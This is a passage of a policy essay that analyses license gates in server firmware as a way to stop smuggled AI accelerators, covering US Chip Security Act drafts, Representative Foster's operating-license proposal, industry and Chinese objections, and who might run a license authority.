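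Gates that each control fewer accelerators can interrupt a training job more often, because there are more gates to fail. Suppose a job runs on 16,384 accelerators and each gate has a 1% chance of failing in a year. A gate in every accelerator would lead to about 164 failures a year, compared with about 20 for a gate in every eight-GPU server and two or three for a gate in every 72-GPU rack. The total number of accelerators affected is the same in each case, but a synchronous training job stops at every failure. Even 164 stops would add only about 5% to the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run.

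Faults shared by many gates are a bigger concern, and the BMC has an advantage here. A bug in Nvidia's accelerator firmware could stop servers from every manufacturer, whereas a bug in one manufacturer's BMC firmware would leave other manufacturers' servers running. The advantage would be smaller if many manufacturers bought their BMC firmware from the same supplier.

### Is a BMC gate worth having as a stopgap?

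The argument for a stopgap is that manufacturers could add a BMC gate to new servers years before chips with built-in gates displaced older ones. It would not have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne argue that hardware controls only need to make evasion not worthwhile for most people in most circumstances. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers must start work before controls are needed because hardware takes so long to change. A BMC gate would also give a license authority early practice in registering servers, renewing licenses and handling appeals.

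The gate would be most useful against companies that inspectors can visit. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because a larger group might include a whistleblower. A group that small would find it hard to move thousands of accelerators without being noticed. But Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of employees, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the group being small.

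The reply to the stopgap argument is strong in the case of smugglers, because a weak gate would expose every lawful server to outages while a capable evader removed it. In the earlier example, evasion cost $30,500 a server, and a stopped server lost about $1,100 of computing a day. If there were 28 lawful servers for every smuggled one, a one-day outage of all the lawful servers would cost their owners about as much as the gate had cost the smugglers. This comparison leaves out the gate's main benefit, which is any smuggling that the extra cost prevents, but that benefit would be small if smugglers could recover the cost in four weeks.

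A check in the accelerator's firmware could be about as quick to develop as a BMC gate, and it would stay with the accelerator. A BMC gate therefore makes most sense as a stopgap if the accelerator's manufacturer will not cooperate, or if existing accelerators lack something the check needs, such as protected memory for recording used licenses. Using both gates would make evasion harder, but a fault in either one could stop a lawful server.

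Manufacturers could start with a trial version that never cut the power. The BMC would request licenses, check them, and record each time it would have stopped the server. If a license fault would have stopped hundreds of lawful servers, the authority could find it in the record and fix it before any of them lost power. The trial would not stop a smuggler, but it would produce evidence on false stoppages that designers of a gate in the accelerator would also need.

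## Who could require such a gate, and who would accept it?

The US Department of Commerce could probably make a license gate a condition of exporting AI servers, since it already decides which advanced chips may leave the country and on what terms. No law requires it to, and as of early December 2026 the bill closest to passing would only make exporters track their chips. Buyers would find a gate much harder to accept than a tracker, because a gate would let someone else stop their machines.

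### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Senate later included it in its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that on December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the act needed to enter the final House and Senate version of the defense bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released that version or put it to a vote. Eastland's sources say the final version makes few changes to the chip bills, but the wording may still differ from the published drafts.

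The most detailed draft is the July 2025 *Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025). It would give Commerce one year to require location verification for advanced chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them to another foreign country, or transfers them within one. It also covers computers, so it would apply to a complete AI server. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) keeps the one-year deadline and requires "reliable verification" of whether a product has been illegally diverted.

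Under the July draft, exporters could comply through periodic on-site audits, regular certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips, or signals between the chips and a trusted server. Commerce could also accept other methods. Companies with export licenses would have to report credible information that a product had moved, reached a different user, or been tampered with.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, explained the signal method in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). A trusted device at a known location sends a GPU a challenge, which the GPU signs with its secret key and returns. If the reply takes less than 10 microseconds, the GPU is within a mile, because light can travel only about 1.5 kilometers each way in that time. A server in another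 city would locate the GPU much less precisely. The policy researcher Tim Fist expected such tracking to identify only the country, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

Audits would be the weakest of the permitted methods. The Liaw case allegedly involved replica servers set out for inspectors, and Foster mentions a Singapore data center that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty a week or two later.

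The July draft would also let Commerce keep a record of each product's location and user. A license authority would need almost the same record to decide which servers' licenses to renew, so the act could provide part of what a gate needs without requiring one.

### Why the act would not create a gate

The July draft states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a product's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A license gate fits that description because it stops any server whose license has expired, even without anyone sending a stop command.

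Congress's decision not to order a gate does not forbid one, so Commerce might still require it under its existing powers. US law already gives Commerce broad authority to block or allow advanced chip exports without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An exporter could argue that Congress had considered off switches and chosen not to order them, so the legal position would be open to dispute.

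Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms within a year, including their costs, their effect on performance, and any new vulnerabilities. The original bill listed methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired products as a study topic, which is the closest it came to license checks. The July draft appears to delete that topic but keeps a general category that could include it. Commerce could offer faster export licensing to companies that adopted a stronger mechanism, and would have two years after the study to require any mechanism it found appropriate. If Congress passed such a text in December 2026, that requirement might not take effect until late 2029.

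### Foster's plan for operating licenses

Foster wanted more than location checks from the start. In May 2025 he told Reuters that his bill would direct regulators to write two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and one for preventing them from starting without a proper license. He acknowledged that the second would be technically harder. By the end of the month, he was saying that the newly introduced bill would study licensing but not mandate it.

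Foster plans to try again. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on November 12, 2026, he said he would propose a law next year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the system would verify the license before a chip could connect. It is unclear whether the system would stop an unlicensed GPU from computing at all or only from joining a network. A check that only blocked connections would leave a single eight-GPU server usable.

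In his 2025 talk, Foster describes a GPU that would check its license against a trusted timer whenever it started. The owner would renew the license about every six months. If the GPU checked only at startup, as he describes, a smuggled server could use the rest of its license and then keep running until its next restart. Foster also says the startup sequence must have no debug mode that bypasses the check, and that Nvidia's public documents are inconsistent about whether one exists. He puts the check in the GPU module, so his plan would not need the BMC.

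He wants the licenses to do more than stop smugglers. Each renewal would be a chance to require the owner of a large cluster to report how they were using it. He also expects international meetings on AI safety to become more serious if governments have to negotiate the conditions for a license.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which should make it easier for Foster to get a hearing. But members who voted for tracking would not necessarily vote for an off switch. The Trump administration had not endorsed even the location bill by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

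### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, Nvidia told congressional staff that tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fake, according to Semafor's reporting, which Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reproduces. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

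An Nvidia product has since weakened the feasibility objection. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that helps customers monitor their GPUs. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech* reports that the software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, enough to fill 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. But these customers have agreed to the tracking, so their use of the software doesn't test whether it works against a smuggler trying to fake a location.

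Nvidia's case against remote shutdown is stronger. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". Attackers have already exploited the AMI flaw, which supports his concern. An expiring license would work without a shutdown command that hackers could steal, but they could still target the license authority.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly avoid this argument by asking only for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to the temperature and power data that chips already transmit. It objects to the trade associations' demand for proof at global scale before deployment, because nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology. This reply would be much weaker in defense of a gate, because no public prototype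 of a gate exists and mistakes would be more serious. A false refusal can stop a server, while a false location reading leads to an inquiry.

### Foreign buyers and Beijing

Buyers might also choose hardware without American controls. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He warns that the new chip bills could have a similar effect and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

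The satellite example is relevant because a gate would give foreign buyers a stronger reason to switch than a tracker would. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence because it counts only shipments inside China, where American export controls and Beijing's policies both favor Huawei. It does not show that buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf are turning away from Nvidia, or that they could find enough comparable chips elsewhere.

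Chinese officials object even to tracking. *Beijing’s Nvidia Refusal*, in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, reports that China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to ask about possible backdoors, while state media described compromised hardware stopping power grids and transport. The Decoder reports that Nvidia denies having any backdoors and describes Fleet Intelligence as read-only software without a kill switch. Beijing called the chip bills a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to add them to the defense bill in July 2026, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

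People can dispute whether a read-only tool has hidden functions, but a license gate would openly do what Chinese officials fear. A foreign authority could stop a Chinese company's servers by declining to sign a file. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from lawful sales of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. If those products had gates, Beijing could ban them or require their removal. Beijing's objections would matter less for smuggled servers, whose holders have no lawful claim to them.

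### Getting server manufacturers to add a gate

Nvidia can decide by itself to require location software for its chips. But a BMC gate would need the cooperation of Dell, HPE, Supermicro and many other server manufacturers, of suppliers such as AMI, and of the large operators that write their own BMC firmware. A manufacturer that adopted the gate first could lose customers to one that waited, so voluntary adoption would probably be slow. If Lenovo, a Chinese company, adopted the gate, it would be installing a control that Beijing opposes.

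An export rule could give all of them the same obligation. The July draft covers computers that contain controlled chips, so a later rule with the same structure could prohibit exporting any such server without a gate. The draft would also let Commerce extend the controls to products made abroad with American technology, which matters because companies assemble many AI servers in Asia. The rule would have to specify whether Nvidia or the server's manufacturer must prove that the finished server has a gate.

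An export rule would also leave servers sold inside the United States without the gate. Smugglers could buy those instead, or put accelerators taken from gated servers into their empty chassis. The Commerce Department could not use an export rule to require the gate on domestic servers, but a manufacturer might install it in every server to avoid making two versions. American owners would then risk having their servers wrongly stopped by a measure meant for exports.

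### Servers that somebody already owns

Older servers are a harder legal problem. The July draft's requirement takes effect when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a product, so it would not apply to a server that stayed in one place with the same owner. It could apply if the server were resold within the country, but a data center might keep the server for its whole useful life.

For future sales, Commerce could write into the export license that the buyer agrees to install specified firmware later, including a license gate. The server's manufacturer would put the same terms in the sales contract. This would be much easier to defend than changing a server without the buyer's agreement. A manufacturer that secretly installed firmware able to shut down a customer's server could face claims for breach of contract or under computer-misuse laws. The result might depend on the country,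 and a court outside the United States might not accept an American regulation as a defense.

Without a legal duty, the manufacturer would have to persuade the owner to accept the gate, perhaps by offering a longer warranty, cheaper support or earlier delivery of new chips. Nvidia's November decision relies on similar leverage, since a cloud company that wants its next accelerators has good reason to accept the tracking. Governments also have leverage. On November 17, Commerce said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and it could exempt companies that gated the servers they already had.

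A small discount might be enough to compensate buyers for the ordinary risk of an outage. Suppose a shared fault stopped every gated server for one day in ten years. At $1,100 of computing a day, each server would lose an average of $110 a year, or $550 over five years. That is about 0.24% of the $227,000 price per server in the failed Thai order. A discount would do less to reassure a buyer who feared that a foreign government might deliberately stop the servers.

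Manufacturers should not withhold security fixes from owners who refuse the gate. Those owners would keep running BMCs with known flaws, which attackers could use to reach other machines. If one file contained both the fixes and the gate, some lawful owners would put off installing it. None of these incentives would affect a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and cannot openly order the next generation.

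### Choosing the license authority

A license authority must be willing to refuse some requests but unable to refuse them for bad reasons. The table compares four candidates. Its entries are judgments, since no such authority exists for AI servers.

| Authority | Conflict of interest | Power to coerce | Appeal for a refused operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Loses sales by refusing customers, but could gain by retiring old chips | Could stop servers from every manufacturer that uses its chips | A contract claim, unless the law provides an outside appeal |
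| Server manufacturer | The same, with an added incentive to be more lenient than rivals | Limited to the servers it made | A contract claim, unless the law provides an outside appeal |
| National regulator | Faces pressure from industry and political leaders | Could stop servers in other countries during an unrelated dispute | A domestic process that foreign operators may not trust |
| Several states together | Members have different interests, which may partly balance | Requires agreement, although a blocking group could still stop renewals | A joint panel that the states would have to create |

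A chipmaker would know its products best, but it would be deciding whether to disable its own customers' machines. Semafor reported that Nvidia's general counsel called a proposed condition for H200 exports a deal-killer. The condition would require sellers to know who their cloud customers were. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of its chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. A chipmaker could also abuse the role by refusing to renew licenses for old accelerators whose owners were slow to buy new ones.

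Server manufacturers would have the same conflict, and there are more of them. If each issued licenses for its own products, a front company could buy from whichever manufacturer checked its customers least. The charges against Supermicro's co-founder, who is presumed innocent, also illustrate the risk that a senior person at the license issuer might take part in the smuggling.

A national regulator doesn't sell servers, and because it already handles export licenses, it could start sooner than an international body. But it has conflicts of interest too. The Business Times reports that the Trump administration allowed H200 sales to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in approving them. A regulator also answers to political leaders who might want to use license renewals as leverage in a tariff or military dispute.

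Foster argues that other democracies would not accept an American president deciding alone which GPUs may run. He proposes dividing the signing power among six countries so that any four could issue a license and no single government could block one. He has in mind countries that control important steps in chip manufacturing, such as the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan. This might reassure buyers in allied countries, but it would do little to reassure China, which would see a group of American allies controlling its servers. An agreement meant to bind both sides would therefore need China among the signers.

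### What a refused operator could do

An appeal has to move quickly because the server's current license keeps running down. In the earlier seven-day example, a refused operator has 6.5 days left, and few courts would decide a case in that time. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so Congress would have to create a proper right of appeal for operating licenses.

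The authority could issue temporary licenses while an independent panel considered an operator's appeal. But if appeals took 30 days, a smuggler who appealed would get about $33,000 of extra computing from each server, slightly more than the $30,500 it would cost to move the accelerators in the earlier example. To limit this abuse, the authority could grant temporary licenses in disputes over ownership records or late paperwork, but not when an inspector had found servers missing. An operator with missing servers could still appeal, but its servers would stay off until the panel decided.

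Having to compensate for wrongful shutdowns would give the authority a reason to be careful. Mistakenly stopping 1,000 servers for ten days would waste about $11 million of computing time. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the whole location-tracking bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. A regulator that had to pay for its mistakes would therefore need a much larger budget than one that only tracked chips.
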